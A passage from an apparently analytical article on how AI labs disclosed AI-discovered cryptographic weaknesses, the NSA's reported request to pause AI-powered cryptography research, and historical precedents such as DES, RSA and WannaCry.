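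The labs may still have been right to look for the flaw, since an adversary might have found it anyway. But the benefit of finding it depends heavily on how quickly people act on the warning, and a warning that leaves out the algorithm is harder to act on.

### How the companies disclosed their findings

Anthropic and OpenAI have handled three sets of findings since the summer in quite different ways.

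| Finding | Who heard first | Wait before publication | What the public received |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK | Its designers, then US officials and industry partners | Four to eight weeks | A paper and working code |
| Lattice papers | Outside cryptographers and US officials | Two weeks | Papers and checked proofs |
| Undisclosed discoveries | US officials | No publication date | A warning without the method or the algorithm |

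The difference mostly reflects how dangerous the results were. Publishing the HAWK and lattice results couldn't help anyone attack a working system. In July, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found a flaw with an immediate real-world effect, and said that academia, government and industry would all have to help answer that question. In practice, the US government and the companies settled it between themselves a few months later.

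Even the two-week wait for the lattice papers caused trouble. Knodel attributes part of it to a Nature story on 26 November, ten days after Anthropic shared its drafts, that speculated about a devastating breakthrough. People then became more suspicious when CIRG's website appeared, although its members had set the group up to give calm advice. Knodel writes that "sometimes responsible communication means waiting to communicate", and would have liked everyone to wait patiently.

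That is good advice for journalists, but researchers can't count on other people to be patient. News that something existed leaked within days, and the rumors named the wrong algorithm, though the method apparently stayed private. A short private review can therefore protect the details but probably can't prevent public alarm. It would help if researchers agreed in advance on a sentence that rules out the worst rumors, such as "this does not affect RSA", and published it as soon as rumors start.

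In their joint statement of 5 December about the undisclosed discoveries, Anthropic and OpenAI said they test models before release to learn what the models can do and to find weaknesses early, which gives defenders time to act. They withheld the details and said they were increasing safeguards so that their commercial and internal models wouldn't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

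In March, Google disclosed only part of its research on quantum attacks against the cryptography behind cryptocurrencies. Its researchers had new estimates of the quantum computing such attacks would need, but they withheld the underlying circuits. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (2026), they published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets outsiders verify the estimates without seeing the circuits.

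The AI companies could perhaps do the same for the undisclosed discoveries. A proof that an attack on a named algorithm takes at most a certain number of steps would end the argument over indirect clues, and would let the owner of an old security chip decide whether to replace it. Every rival would also learn from it where to look and roughly how much improvement to expect. The government may have decided that this would reveal too much, though rivals already know from its warning that there is something to find.

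### The pause in research

The restrictions go further than the joint statement suggested. On 6 December, Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, according to one source, and Google's stopped in November. Axios was less sure that every lab had complied (VandeHei 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*). The New York Times had earlier reported that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates with it (relayed in Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

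The NSA is also considering security clearances for sensitive work of this kind, limits on what commercial users can do, and a right to see significant findings first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. The table sorts the measures by Goldwasser's distinction.

| Measure | Status | Delays disclosure | Slows research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding methods and dates | In force | Yes | Only indirectly |
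| Stopping models from helping with new attacks | In progress | No | Yes, for outside researchers too |
| Pausing work at the labs | Reported | No | Yes |
| Clearances and a first look for the NSA | Under consideration | Yes | Yes |

Goldwasser's argument supports the first row and counts against most of the others. The companies nevertheless cite her warning that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The citation is in a paragraph of their joint statement about why they test their models, which is consistent with her view. But if Reuters is right, both companies had already stopped some of the research she was defending, and they didn't mention this in the statement.

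The case for the pause is serious. VandeHei reports that the labs had told the government they hadn't cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. If the labs pause before they finish developing an attack, no one can steal a finished one from them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government had "correctly" claimed the decision about "who sees what when" for itself.

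Mowshowitz, who also thinks the government should decide, doubts that a pause would help much. He estimates that it would gain between a few months and a year or two. The labs are still training more capable models, so anyone who stole one could repeat the cryptography research with it. Meanwhile, defenders wouldn't know what was about to break. If Chinese models really are 90 days behind, Anthropic's pause of nearly two months has already used up most of the lead.

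Critics outside the labs were harsher. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans couldn't, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limiting researchers could leave the public and the government more exposed. Castro works for ITIF, a think tank that technology companies help fund, but Geller (2026) found independent experts saying much the same in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*. One of Reuters's sources said that some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

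### How long a secret lasts, and who benefits

The history of DES, the cipher that Triple DES later extended, complicates Soghoian's remark. In 1974, while designing DES, IBM's cryptographers discovered a powerful new kind of attack. They built the cipher to resist it and kept the discovery secret at the NSA's request. Academics didn't publish the same idea until about 1990, so a government kept a monopoly over a piece of mathematics for about 16 years, and DES users were safer because of it.

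Other secrets were kept for less time. Clifford Cocks, at the British signals agency GCHQ, worked out the idea behind RSA in 1973, and three academics rediscovered it in 1977. For HAWK, the gap was only weeks. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack in June. Qtonic Quantum reports that another researcher used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to produce a separate, weaker attack by a different mathematical route, in a draft dated 17 July. Anthropic and OpenAI also found the undisclosed weaknesses separately.

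These examples suggest that Goldwasser is right about containment now, even if she would have been wrong in 1974. When several groups have similar models and can use them on the same target for $100,000, no group should expect to be the only one with a result for long.

Anyone who holds a secret attack can use it until others find it too. The NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so if it saw every important finding first, it could choose between getting a flaw fixed and exploiting it. It chose to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows, reportedly for more than five years. After someone stole the NSA's attack code, criminals used it in the WannaCry outbreak of May 2017, which disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England. Microsoft had issued a patch two months earlier, but many of the hospitals hadn't installed it.

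The same choice is less likely here because the agency is telling everyone to abandon the schemes in question. A deadline would still be useful. Software researchers commonly give a manufacturer 90 days before they publish a flaw. That is far too short for replacing an algorithm everywhere, but the government could at least commit to naming the affected algorithm by a fixed date.

A long pause could also harm the replacements. Altman pointed out, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, that developing new algorithms still means finding attacks, which can probably be applied to older algorithms too. The labs therefore can't easily stop looking for attacks on elliptic curves while they continue to test new schemes. If the pause covers candidate algorithms and lasts until HQC's standard is final, manufacturers may start putting HQC into chips before anyone has properly tried to break it with the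 strongest models.
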